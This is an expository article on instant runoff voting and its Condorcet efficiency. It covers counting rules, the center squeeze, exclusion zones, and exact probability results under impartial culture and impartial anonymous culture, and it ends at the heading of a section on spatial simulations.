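# How often instant runoff voting elects the Condorcet winner

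## Instant runoff voting, the Condorcet winner and Condorcet efficiency

Instant runoff voting (IRV) chooses one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Officials repeatedly remove the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfer those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, until one candidate holds a majority. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head. IRV usually elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, but not always. Estimates of how often it fails depend heavily on how researchers make them.

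The Condorcet winner is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and political philosopher who proposed judging candidates by comparing them two at a time. He also showed that an electorate may have no candidate who wins every comparison (Foley and Maskin, 2025).

Australia uses IRV to elect its House of Representatives, and India uses it to elect its president, according to a June 2026 overview by MIT Election Lab. In the United States, Alaska and Maine use it for statewide races, and 36 cities and three counties also use it. Americans call it ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting, and the British call it the alternative vote. Academics also call it the Hare rule.

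Voters and legislators are still deciding whether to use instant runoff voting (IRV). Alaskans voted on repeal in November 2026, two years after an earlier repeal failed by 743 votes. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, put the unofficial vote for keeping the system at 53.5 percent. Foley, a law professor, and Maskin, an economist, prefer a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The practical gain from switching depends on how often IRV already elects that candidate, though whether that candidate should win is a separate question.

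### The count, step by step

1. Count each ballot for the candidate it ranks first. A candidate with more than half the ballots wins, and the count stops.
2. If nobody has more than half, eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots.
3. Move each of the eliminated candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race. A ballot that ranks nobody still in the race is exhausted and leaves the count.
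4. A candidate who now has more than half of the remaining ballots wins. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 4 counts only the remaining ballots. Exhausted ballots shrink that total, so a candidate can win the last round with half or less of all ballots cast. Versions of the rule also differ on ties for last place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* removes all the tied candidates at once, while other versions use a tie-breaking rule to pick one of them. The difference seldom matters in large electorates.

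Ballots become exhausted because many voters do not rank every candidate. A ballot that leaves some candidates unranked is a truncated ballot, and one that ranks a single candidate is a bullet vote. In a four-candidate race, a ballot that ranks two candidates is truncated but is not a bullet vote. Some voters truncate by choice, and others do so because the rules limit how many candidates they can rank. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) note in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* that Minneapolis allows only three rankings, however many candidates run. Some Australian elections require voters to number every candidate, a system that ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, calls full preferential voting.

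### Pairwise contests and the Condorcet winner

A pairwise contest compares two candidates using the ranked ballots already cast in the election. Candidate X beats candidate Y when more ballots rank X above Y than Y above X. A candidate who beats every other candidate in this way is the Condorcet winner. An election with n candidates has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise contests, so there are three contests for three candidates and six for four. An election has at most one Condorcet winner, since two of them would each have to beat the other.

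The usual convention for truncated ballots, which Graham-Squire and McCune adopt under the name "weak order model", treats all unranked candidates as tied for last. A bullet vote for A therefore counts for A against B and against C, but doesn't count for either candidate in the contest between B and C. This means a candidate can win a pairwise contest without a majority of all ballots, since winning only takes more ballots than the opponent. In a three-candidate race, a ballot that ranks A first and B second and leaves C blank is equivalent to a complete ranking.

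This convention for reading ballots can misrepresent voters' preferences. A voter who marks only A may well prefer B to C but not have bothered to record it.

### A worked example

In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe an invented election with three candidates and 480 ballots, 50 of which are bullet votes.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
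|---:|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 130 | A | C | B |
| 30 | A | – | – |
| 40 | B | A | C |
| 120 | B | C | A |
| 10 | B | – | – |
| 50 | C | A | B |
| 70 | C | B | A |
| 10 | C | – | – |

A has 180 first preferences, B has 170 and C has 130. A majority of the 480 ballots is 241, so no candidate wins in the first round and IRV eliminates C. Of C's ballots, 50 move to A, 70 move to B, and the 10 bullet votes for C are exhausted. B wins the final round by 240 votes to 230. B's 240 votes are a majority of the 470 ballots still in the count, but exactly half of the 480 cast.

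The pairwise count uses the same ballots.

| Contest | Ballots for the first | Ballots for the second | Ballots ranking neither | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A against B | 230 | 240 | 10 | B |
| A against C | 220 | 250 | 10 | C |
| B against C | 190 | 260 | 30 | C |

C ranks above A on 250 ballots, the 130 that rank C first and the 120 that rank the candidates B, C, A. C ranks above B on 260 ballots, the same 130 and the 130 that rank the candidates A, C, B. (McCune and colleagues print 230 as the number preferring B to C, but their table of ballots adds up to 190. C beats B on either figure.) C therefore beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner, but IRV elects B. An election that has a Condorcet winner whom the voting rule does not elect is a Condorcet failure.

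The first line of the pairwise table matches the final round of the IRV count, 240 to 230 with 10 ballots for neither candidate. The two match because once two candidates are left, each ballot counts for whichever it ranks higher, as in a pairwise contest. A Condorcet winner who reaches the final round therefore always wins, so IRV can fail to elect one only by eliminating them earlier. Here C was eliminated first because IRV never counted the second preferences of the 250 voters who ranked A or B first and C second.

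C is the Condorcet winner whatever the missing rankings would have been. If all 30 voters who marked only A preferred B to C, C would still beat B by 260 to 220. If all 10 who marked only B preferred A to C, C would still beat A by 250 to 230. The IRV result is less secure, because A and B would have tied at 240 if the 10 voters who marked only C had all ranked A second.

IRV can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when no ballots are truncated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which 21 voters each rank all four candidates. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. First preferences are 8 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and none for D. IRV would eliminate D and then C. All six of C's ballots would go to B, who would beat A by 13 to 8 in the final round.

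### Cycles

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Foley and Maskin illustrate this with an electorate in which 35 percent of voters rank the candidates x, y, z; 34 percent rank them y, z, x; and 31 percent rank them z, x, y. Then 66 percent prefer x to y, 69 percent prefer y to z, and 65 percent prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. When the leading candidates form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner. But if a fourth candidate beat x, y and z, that candidate would be the Condorcet winner despite the cycle among the other three. An exact tie in a pairwise contest can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner, though this is rare with thousands of voters.

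IRV still elects a winner here. It eliminates z, whose ballots transfer to x, and x wins with 66 percent. A majority prefers z to x, but this is not a Condorcet failure because the election has no Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet method is any voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Condorcet methods differ only in how they choose a winner when there is a cycle. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. In the example above, that is x, who loses to z by 65 to 35. Black's method resolves cycles with the Borda count, which gives candidates more points for higher rankings, and elects y in the same example. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, propose a newer method adapted from PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages.

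### Condorcet efficiency and the choice of denominator

The standard measure of a rule's record is its Condorcet efficiency:

Condorcet efficiency = (elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner) ÷ (elections that have a Condorcet winner)

Theoretical work treats the fraction as a conditional probability. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) defines it as the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner, given that one exists. *Condorcet Efficiency*, by Gehrlein and Valognes, uses the same definition and allows voters to be indifferent between candidates. The corresponding failure rate is the number of Condorcet failures divided by the same denominator, so efficiency and the failure rate add up to 100 percent.

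A Condorcet method has a Condorcet efficiency of 100 percent on any set of elections, by definition. IRV's efficiency depends on which elections are studied or, in a calculation or simulation, on the voter model, which is the set of assumptions used to generate voters' rankings.

The figure also depends on which elections are counted in the denominator, and authors differ on this. Many elections end in the first round because more than half the voters rank one candidate first. That candidate beats every rival pairwise, since those voters prefer that candidate to all the others. Foley and Maskin note that such a candidate wins under IRV, under a Condorcet method and under plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first preferences. A Condorcet failure is therefore impossible in these elections, as it is in any two-candidate race that doesn't end in a tie.

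Graham-Squire and McCune therefore exclude elections won by a first-round majority. Their database holds 182 American elections, all of which went to at least a second round. Wilson and Pritchard's definition, by contrast, includes every case with a Condorcet winner, even those decided by a first-round majority.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 IRV elections divide as follows, with cycles made unrealistically common so that their effect is visible.

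| Type of election | Number | IRV elects the Condorcet winner | Condorcet failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-round majority | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| No first-round majority, Condorcet winner exists | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| No first-round majority, no Condorcet winner | 100 | – | – |

There are 40 failures, and at least four defensible ways to turn them into a rate.

| Denominator | Calculation | Failure rate |
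|---|---:|---:|
| All elections | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Elections with a Condorcet winner | 40 ÷ 900 | 4.4% |
| Elections without a first-round majority | 40 ÷ 500 | 8.0% |
| Elections without a first-round majority but with a Condorcet winner | 40 ÷ 400 | 10.0% |

IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 86 percent of all the elections, and another 10 percent had no Condorcet winner. Condorcet efficiency in the standard sense excludes that 10 percent, so it is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6 percent. Subtracting the 4 percent in the first line from 100 would be wrong because it would count the elections with no Condorcet winner as successes.

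In real elections, where cycles are rare, the first two denominators are nearly equal, and so are the last two. Leaving out elections with a first-round majority makes a larger difference, which depends on how many such elections there are. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 elections had produced a first-round majority, and the other 200 had split in the same proportions as before. There would then be 16 failures, and the rate over all elections would fall from 4 percent to 1.6 percent, while the rate among elections without a first-round majority would stay at 8 percent.

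The right denominator depends on the use. A city that wants to know how many failures to expect over the coming decades should count all its elections, including easy victories. Someone comparing IRV with a Condorcet method will prefer to count only races in which the two could have disagreed, since the others teach nothing about how they differ. With real ballots, this narrower count leaves fewer elections, so each failure changes the rate more. In a set of 182, one additional failure raises the rate by more than half a percentage point.

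## How instant runoff can eliminate the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner would win the final round of an IRV election, which is a pairwise contest, so they can lose only by coming last in an earlier round. How easily that can happen depends on how many candidates run and how first preferences divide among them. If no round ends in a tie, several simple conditions rule it out, whether ballots are complete or truncated.

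### When a Condorcet winner is safe

Many counts stop once a candidate has a majority of the remaining ballots, even if more than two candidates are left. This can't hurt a Condorcet winner who is still in the race. Suppose A has such a majority while C, the Condorcet winner, is still in. Every ballot in A's pile ranks A above C, and every ballot that ranks C above A is in another candidate's pile. A's pile is larger than all the others combined, so A would beat C pairwise, which contradicts C being the Condorcet winner.

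With three candidates, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, C, exactly when C has the fewest first preferences, as McCune and Wilson (2026) note in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* If C does not have the fewest, C either wins outright or reaches the final two and wins there. If C does have the fewest, neither rival can have a first-round majority, because a rival with a majority would beat C pairwise, so C is eliminated. In the example from McCune and colleagues, C was eliminated this way with 130 of 480 first preferences. With four or more candidates, the Condorcet winner can also survive the first round and be eliminated later.

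A Condorcet winner with more than a third of first preferences always wins, however many candidates run. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, proves this and extends it to Condorcet winners who pass one third through transfers. When three or more candidates remain, the one in last place has at most a third of the ballots still in the count. A remaining candidate's share of the ballots never falls, because the candidate keeps every ballot already received and the total never grows. A candidate who passes one third therefore reaches the final two, where a Condorcet winner beats any opponent.

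No lower threshold would give the same guarantee. Suppose 1,000 voters give A 335 first preferences, B 334 and C 331, and all of A's and B's supporters rank C second. C would beat A by 665 to 335 and B by 666 to 334, but IRV eliminates C first.

Some Condorcet winners with less than a third of first preferences are also safe from elimination. Morton shows that two candidates are certain to reach the final round if each has more first preferences than all the remaining candidates combined. If the leader has 45 percent and the Condorcet winner has 28 percent, the remaining candidates together have 27 percent, so none of them can pass 28 percent through transfers.

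At the other extreme, a Condorcet winner may have no first preferences at all. Morton gives this example:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B | D |
| 35% | B | C | D | A |
| 25% | D | C | B | A |

Suppose no voter ranks candidate C first, but C beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25 in head-to-head contests. C is the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminates C first, then D, and B beats A by 60 to 40 in the final round. A Condorcet winner can have no first preferences only if there are at least four candidates. With three, one of the other two would have a majority of first preferences and would therefore be the Condorcet winner.

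Morton points out that C's position as Condorcet winner depends on the lower rankings of voters who ranked another candidate first. If more than 60 percent of D's supporters had ranked B above C, B would have been the Condorcet winner, and the IRV count would have been the same. He concludes that a Condorcet winner with little first-preference support often has an unstable claim. In this example, though, more than 15 percent of the electorate would have to change their rankings to overturn C's claim.

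IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner, but it never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival one against one. Grofman and Feld (2004) give a short proof in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*. The IRV winner has a majority in some round against at least one remaining rival, and so beats that rival pairwise. Plurality rule can elect a Condorcet loser. As an example, they cite the 1970 US Senate election in New York, which the Conservative candidate James Buckley won while two more liberal opponents shared about 60 percent of the vote. Buckley would arguably have lost to either of them alone.

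When instant runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner in a three-candidate race, the other two candidates meet in the final round, and the one more voters prefer wins. The winner is therefore always the second-best candidate by pairwise results.

### Voters on a line

So far the rankings could take any form, but political preferences often have more structure. Suppose all voters agree on the order of the candidates from left to right, and each voter likes the candidates less and less going in either direction from their favorite. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of a voter's liking for the candidates rises to one peak and then falls.

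With the candidates in the order A, B, C, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks B last, which rules out two of the six rankings. Only 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! rankings of k candidates are single-peaked, or 16 of 120 for five candidates. Voters who rank candidates by their distance along a line always have single-peaked preferences.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) sketches a proof of this result, the median voter theorem. If an odd number of voters are ordered from left to right by their favorite candidates, the median voter's favorite, M, beats every other candidate head to head. The median voter and everyone to that voter's right prefer M to any candidate on M's left, because their own favorites are M or someone further right. Together they are more than half the electorate.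 The same argument applies to any candidate on M's right.

If M withdraws, the theorem applies again to the remaining candidates, and so on. The pairwise contests therefore rank all the candidates in a single order, without cycles. IRV can still eliminate the Condorcet winner in these electorates.

### The center squeeze

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and each ranks the nearest candidate first. Three candidates stand at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.68.

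| Candidate | Position | First preferences | Final round | Against the middle candidate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 40% | 49% | Loses 40–60 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 19% | – | – |
| Right | 0.68 | 41% | 51% | Loses 41–59 |

The boundaries between the candidates' supporters fall at the midpoints, 0.40 and 0.59. The middle candidate, who shares the median voter's position of 0.50, gets only the 19 percent of voters between those points and is eliminated first. Voters between 0.40 and 0.49 then move to the left candidate, and those between 0.49 and 0.59 move to the right candidate, who wins by 51 to 49.

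In a center squeeze, a middle candidate is eliminated early because rivals on both sides take most of the first preferences that candidate might have received. The best-known American cases are the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House. The idea comes from one-dimensional politics, but McCune and Wilson also apply it in two dimensions, where a candidate near the center of the electorate can be eliminated first.

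The middle candidate in the example can't avoid elimination by changing position between the two rivals. When voters are spread evenly, a candidate between two others gets a vote share equal to half the distance between them, here half of 0.38, or 0.19. Moving toward one rival gains voters on that side but loses as many on the other. The middle candidate's share would grow only if the rivals were farther apart.

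When the rivals stand at equal distances d on either side of 0.50, the middle candidate gets a share d of the first-choice votes and each rival gets (1 − d)/2. The middle candidate is last when d is less than 1/3, so both rivals must stand between 1/6 and 5/6. Rivals closer to the ends leave the middle candidate with too many votes to finish last.

A squeeze can also develop over several rounds. Grofman and Feld put evenly spread voters on a scale from 0 to 100 and candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. Their first preferences are 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5 and 19 percent, so the candidate at 50, who is the Condorcet winner, would win under plurality rule. IRV instead removes the two outermost candidates, whose ballots all go to the candidates at 29 and 71. Those two rise to 39.5 percent each, and the candidate at 50, still on 21 percent, is eliminated next. The final round is a tie because the example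 is symmetrical.

Grofman and Feld prove that this reversal cannot happen with four or fewer candidates and single-peaked preferences, where IRV elects the Condorcet winner whenever plurality does. With three candidates, the plurality leader is not eliminated first and so reaches the final round, which a Condorcet winner always wins. With four, the leader could be eliminated second only if both other remaining candidates overtook them using the first eliminated candidate's ballots. Those ballots go to that candidate's neighbors on the line, so the two overtaking candidates must be on either side of the eliminated candidate, with the leader at one end of the line. But a Condorcet winner at the end already has a majority and cannot be eliminated, because the median voter and everyone on that side of the median rank them first.

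IRV can squeeze out a middle candidate because it eliminates whoever has the fewest first preferences. Eliminating candidates one by one is not enough to cause a squeeze. The Coombs rule also does this, but it removes the candidate with the most last places. Grofman and Feld prove that it always elects the Condorcet winner when voters have single-peaked preferences and rank candidates sincerely. Only the candidates at the two ends of the line can be anyone's last choice, so a candidate between them is never at risk of elimination.

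### How far from the center the winner can be

IRV can eliminate the median voter's favorite, but in some cases it can't elect an extremist instead. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) gives the exact limit for voters spread evenly from 0 to 1. If any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner does too. The paper calls such a region an exclusion zone because a single candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning.

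The proof uses the one-third threshold and the half-the-gap rule. IRV removes candidates one at a time, so the zone would have to be down to one candidate before it could empty. If that candidate has rivals on both sides, the rivals are below 1/6 and above 5/6, more than two thirds of the line apart. The candidate in the zone gets half of that gap, which is more than a third of the vote, and so cannot be last. If all the rivals are on one side, the candidate in the zone has a majority and wins.

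No smaller interval around the center works. With candidates at 0.18, 0.50 and 0.81, first preferences split 34, 31.5 and 34.5 percent. IRV eliminates the middle candidate, and the candidate at 0.81 wins the final round by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, although 65.5 percent of voters prefer the middle candidate to the winner. If no candidate is between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects the candidate closest to the center, who is the Condorcet winner.

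The guarantee is useful but loose, because the zone covers two thirds of the electorate and a winner near its edge can be far from the median voter. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) show in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* that under a Condorcet method the smallest exclusion zone is the median point alone. Plurality rule does worse than IRV, because with enough rivals placed to split the vote, it can elect a candidate at any position except the ends of the line.

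If candidates also take random, evenly spread positions, the chance that none of the k candidates is in IRV's zone is (1/3)ᵏ, or 1 in 27 for three candidates and 1 in 243 for five. These figures limit how often an extreme candidate wins, but they don't give the rate of Condorcet failures, because with evenly spread voters IRV elects a candidate inside the zone in every such failure.

### Uneven electorates and more dimensions

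Real voters are not evenly spread. Tomlinson and colleagues (2023) also derive exclusion zones for other symmetric electorates. If voters are more numerous toward the center, the zone lies between the leftmost sixth and the rightmost sixth of voters. It is narrower than the zone for evenly spread voters, but it still contains two thirds of the electorate.

If voters cluster toward the ends instead, the guaranteed zone widens as polarization grows. When a third of voters are in the leftmost quarter of the line and a third are in the rightmost quarter, the zone covers the whole line and so guarantees nothing. If voters are more polarized than that, IRV cannot elect a candidate close to the center when candidates run on both wings.

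Suppose voters lie on a political spectrum from 0 to 1, with 40 percent spread evenly over the leftmost quarter, 40 percent over the rightmost quarter and 20 percent over the half between. With candidates at 0, 0.5 and 1, first preferences are 40, 20 and 40 percent. The middle candidate would beat either rival 60 to 40 head to head but is eliminated first. Adding more candidates doesn't help those near the center. The last candidate left on each wing always has more than a third of the vote against rivals near the center, so those two meet in the final round. In this electorate, nobody between about 0.42 and 0.58 can win if there is a candidate on each side of that range.

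Black's guarantee of a Condorcet winner no longer holds when candidates differ on two or more dimensions, as Caplin and Nalebuff note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991). They prove the weaker result that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win a 64 percent majority against the average voter's favorite position.

IRV's exclusion zones largely disappear as well. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) prove that when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or over a box in any higher number of dimensions, no region smaller than the whole space is an exclusion zone. The proof uses a chain of elections. In the first, a candidate at the exact center, who would beat anyone head-to-head, can lose to another candidate. That winner can lose the next election, and so on, until a candidate in a corner wins. Any exclusion zone must include the center and every position that can win against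 one of its members, so it must include each winner in the chain, up to the corner. Every other position beats the corner head-to-head, so the zone must include the whole space.

This means only that having a moderate candidate in the race no longer rules out any fixed set of extreme positions. It does not mean that corner candidates often win, or that one could win against a candidate at the center.

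Less regular electorates can still have a zone. The same paper constructs such an electorate from a large triangle of voters and a small one, joined by a long thin strip, with distance measured along the two axes. IRV cannot elect anyone at the far, smaller end if any candidate stands elsewhere, because the large triangle holds about 61 percent of voters, and all of them prefer the last remaining candidate outside the far end to anyone in it. This zone results from a majority bloc and has little to do with moderation.

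## Exact probabilities when every ranking is equally likely

The examples so far show how IRV can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Working out how often this happens requires assumptions about how common each kind of electorate is. The two simplest voter models, impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture, treat all candidates alike and ignore ideology. They are simple enough that mathematicians can calculate Condorcet efficiency without simulating elections.

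### Two meanings of "equally likely"

Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently picks a ranking at random. Three candidates allow six rankings, so McCune and Wilson compare each voter's choice to rolling a die. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every possible tally is equally likely. A tally records how many voters chose each ranking, but not which voters.

For example, three voters ranking three candidates can fill in their ballots in 6³ = 216 ways, all equally likely under IC. Those 216 ways produce only 56 different tallies, and under IAC the tallies are equally likely instead.

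| Voters' rankings | Tallies | Ways to produce each tally | Probability under IC | Probability under IAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three the same | 6 | 1 | 6/216 = 2.8% | 6/56 = 10.7% |
| Two the same, one different | 30 | 3 | 90/216 = 41.7% | 30/56 = 53.6% |
| All three different | 20 | 6 | 120/216 = 55.6% | 20/56 = 35.7% |

Two of the 56 tallies produce a cycle, one with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and the other with their reversals. Each of these two tallies can arise from six of the 216 ways of voting, so a cycle has a probability of 12/216, or 5.6 percent, under IC and 2/56, or 3.6 percent, under IAC.

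IAC makes agreement among voters more likely. It is equivalent to having voters choose rankings one after another, with each ranking becoming more likely every time a voter picks it.

The two models differ more in large electorates. Under IC, random differences average out and each ranking's share approaches one sixth. With a million voters, each candidate's share of first preferences is usually within a tenth of a percentage point of one third, so a first-round majority almost never occurs. Under IAC, lopsided elections remain common however many people vote, and 9/16 of three-candidate elections have a first-round majority.

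### From tallies to volumes

Let x₁ to x₆ be the shares of voters with each ranking:

| Share | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |

The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the possible combinations form a five-dimensional solid. As the electorate grows, the possible tallies fill this solid evenly, and the IAC probability of an event approaches the fraction of the solid's volume in which the event occurs. Exact ties lie on boundaries that have no volume, so Wilson and Pritchard can ignore tie-breaking rules in the limit.

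With three candidates, A is a Condorcet winner whom IRV fails to elect when four inequalities hold:

- A beats B: x₁ + x₂ + x₅ > x₃ + x₄ + x₆
- A beats C: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > x₄ + x₅ + x₆
- A has fewer first preferences than B: x₁ + x₂ < x₃ + x₄
- A has fewer first preferences than C: x₁ + x₂ < x₅ + x₆

This volume can be calculated by hand. Let a, b and c be the candidates' first-preference shares. Under IAC their probability density is 120abc, and every split of a candidate's supporters between the two possible second choices is equally likely. A beats C if enough of B's supporters rank A second, which has probability (a + b − c)/2b. Similarly, A beats B with probability (a + c − b)/2c. Multiplying the density by both probabilities gives 30a(a + b − c)(a + c − b). Integrating this over the region where a is the smallest share and neither b nor c exceeds one half gives 17/1728.

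Any of the three candidates could be the one eliminated, so the probability of a Condorcet failure is three times this, or 17/576. Wilson and Pritchard find that antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, elects a Condorcet loser with the same probability. The two probabilities are equal because reversing every ballot turns one event into the other.

### Results under IAC

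Wilson and Pritchard calculate that a three-candidate election has a Condorcet winner with probability 15/16. Among elections with a Condorcet winner, IRV's failure rate is 17/540, which is 17/576 divided by 15/16. Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017) report the same value in *Computations of Volumes and Ehrhart Series in Four Candidates Elections*. IRV's Condorcet efficiency is therefore 523/540, or 96.9 percent, and plurality's is 119/135, or 88.1 percent.

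Out of every 576 three-candidate elections under IAC, on average:

- 324 have a first-round majority.
- 216 have a Condorcet winner but no first-round majority. Plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 64 of these, and IRV fails in 17.
- 36 have no Condorcet winner.

IRV thus avoids almost three quarters of plurality's failures. But among the 216 elections where IRV could have failed, its failure rate is 17/216, or 7.9 percent, instead of 3.1 percent.

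Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, which makes the volumes much harder to compute. In *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, Schürmann (2011) calculated the exact efficiency of plurality by grouping rankings that play the same role in the inequalities, which reduced the 24 variables to 13. Bruns and colleagues calculated the efficiency of a runoff between the top two candidates. In *Polytope Volume by Descent in the Face Lattice*, Bruns and Ichim (2018) then covered IRV, which they call the plurality elimination rule.

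| Large electorates under IAC | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability that a Condorcet winner exists | 93.8% | 83.8% |
| Condorcet efficiency of plurality | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| Condorcet efficiency of a top-two runoff | 96.9% | 91.2% |
| Condorcet efficiency of IRV | 96.9% | 92.9% |

With four candidates, the probability of electing the Condorcet winner is 92.92 percent under IRV and 91.17 percent under a top-two runoff, so eliminating candidates one at a time adds little. With three candidates, the two rules are identical.

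IRV does worse with four candidates partly because the Condorcet winner has to survive two eliminations. In elections that have a Condorcet winner, IRV eliminates that candidate in the first round 2.4 percent of the time and in the second round 4.7 percent. In 0.3 percent of these elections, the Condorcet winner leads on first preferences but is eliminated in the second round. Grofman and Feld's theorem rules this out for four candidates when preferences are single-peaked, but preferences under IAC usually are not.

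The Coombs rule also loses its guarantee without single-peaked preferences. Bruns and Ichim put its efficiency at 93.7 percent under IAC, barely above IRV's.

### Results under IC

Under IC, cycles are more common. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the probability that a particular candidate is the Condorcet winner. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 91.2 percent, with three candidates and 82.5 percent with four. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that this probability falls toward zero as the number of candidates grows.

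The same four inequalities give IRV's efficiency under IC. In a large IC electorate, the shares of the six rankings differ from one sixth by small random amounts that follow a normal distribution. Integrating that distribution over the region the inequalities define gives a 1.13 percent probability that A is the Condorcet winner and has the fewest first preferences. Multiplying by three to cover all the candidates, then dividing by the 91.2 percent probability that a Condorcet winner exists, gives a failure rate of 3.7 percent. IRV's Condorcet efficiency with three candidates is therefore 96.3 percent.

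When a Condorcet winner exists, instant runoff elects that candidate 96.3 percent of the time under impartial culture (IC) and 96.9 percent under impartial anonymous culture (IAC). The two models differ more once elections with a first-round majority are excluded. The failure rate stays at 3.7 percent under IC, where such majorities almost never happen, but rises from 3.1 to 7.9 percent under IAC.

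### Why these models produce few center squeezes

IC and IAC have no middle candidate, so nothing makes one candidate the usual second choice of both rivals' supporters.

In the earlier center squeeze example, the left candidate has 40 percent of first preferences, the middle candidate 19 percent and the right candidate 41 percent. The middle candidate beats the left candidate with second preferences from more than 31 of the right candidate's 41 percentage points, and beats the right candidate with more than 31 of the left candidate's 40. If voters and candidates are arranged on a left-right line, the middle candidate gets all of these second preferences. Under IAC, with the same first preferences, the middle candidate beats the left candidate 24 percent of the time, the right candidate 23 percent of the time, and both about 5.5 percent of the time.

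A candidate with few first preferences is therefore rarely the Condorcet winner under IAC. Most of IRV's failures to elect the Condorcet winner come from chance patterns in second preferences, and are little evidence of how IRV treats moderates.

### Are the models any use?

In real electorates, voters share information, parties and ideologies, so some rankings are far more common than others. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) call IC unrealistic in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, but they use it because many researchers regard it as a worst case for various properties of voting rules. McCune and Wilson defend both models as "useful theoretical baselines". Comparing them with spatial models and real elections helps separate the effects of chance from those of political structure.

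The models are easier to defend as a baseline than IC is as a worst case. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that other ways of drawing rankings can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than IC does. For example, if every voter chooses at random among only ABC, BCA and CAB, a large electorate almost always has a cycle, because about two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. IC isn't the worst case for IRV either, since IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner every time in a polarized electorate.

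### A slight leaning changes the result

IC's predictions also depend on an exact balance between the rankings. The perturbed culture model, which Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967, removes that balance. Each voter adopts one particular ranking, say ABC, with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, notes that for any θ above zero, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner tends to zero as the electorate grows.

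If θ is 1 percent, each voter prefers A to B with probability 50.5 percent, so A's expected lead over B is 1 percent of the number of voters. Random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number of voters.

| Voters | A's expected lead over B | Typical random variation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 voters, chance affects the result much more than the leaning does. With a million, A is almost certain to beat B, and the same calculation applies to A against C and B against C. Under IC, the chance of a cycle would still be 8.8 percent. Durand notes that the perturbed model's prediction fits real elections better, since they nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

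IRV's failures disappear too, because Durand shows that a large perturbed electorate almost certainly has a Super Condorcet Winner. This is a candidate who, in any group of remaining candidates, is the top choice of more than an average share of voters (more than half against one rival, more than a third against two, and so on). A candidate with an above-average share can't be in last place, so IRV never eliminates a Super Condorcet Winner.

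This result depends on how the electorate leans, because the perturbed culture favors a candidate who is popular as both a first and a lower choice. Suppose instead that 99 percent of voters rank three candidates at random and 1 percent come from the polarized electorate described earlier, where first preferences split 40–20–40 and the middle candidate beats either rival by 60 to 40. With ten million voters, the middle candidate is expected to beat each rival head-to-head by 20,000 votes but to trail each by 20,000 first preferences, while random variation in the head-to-head margin is only about 3,200 votes. The middle candidate is therefore almost certain to be the Condorcet winner and to be eliminated first, so IRV's Condorcet efficiency is close to zero.

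## Simulations that place voters and candidates in a policy space

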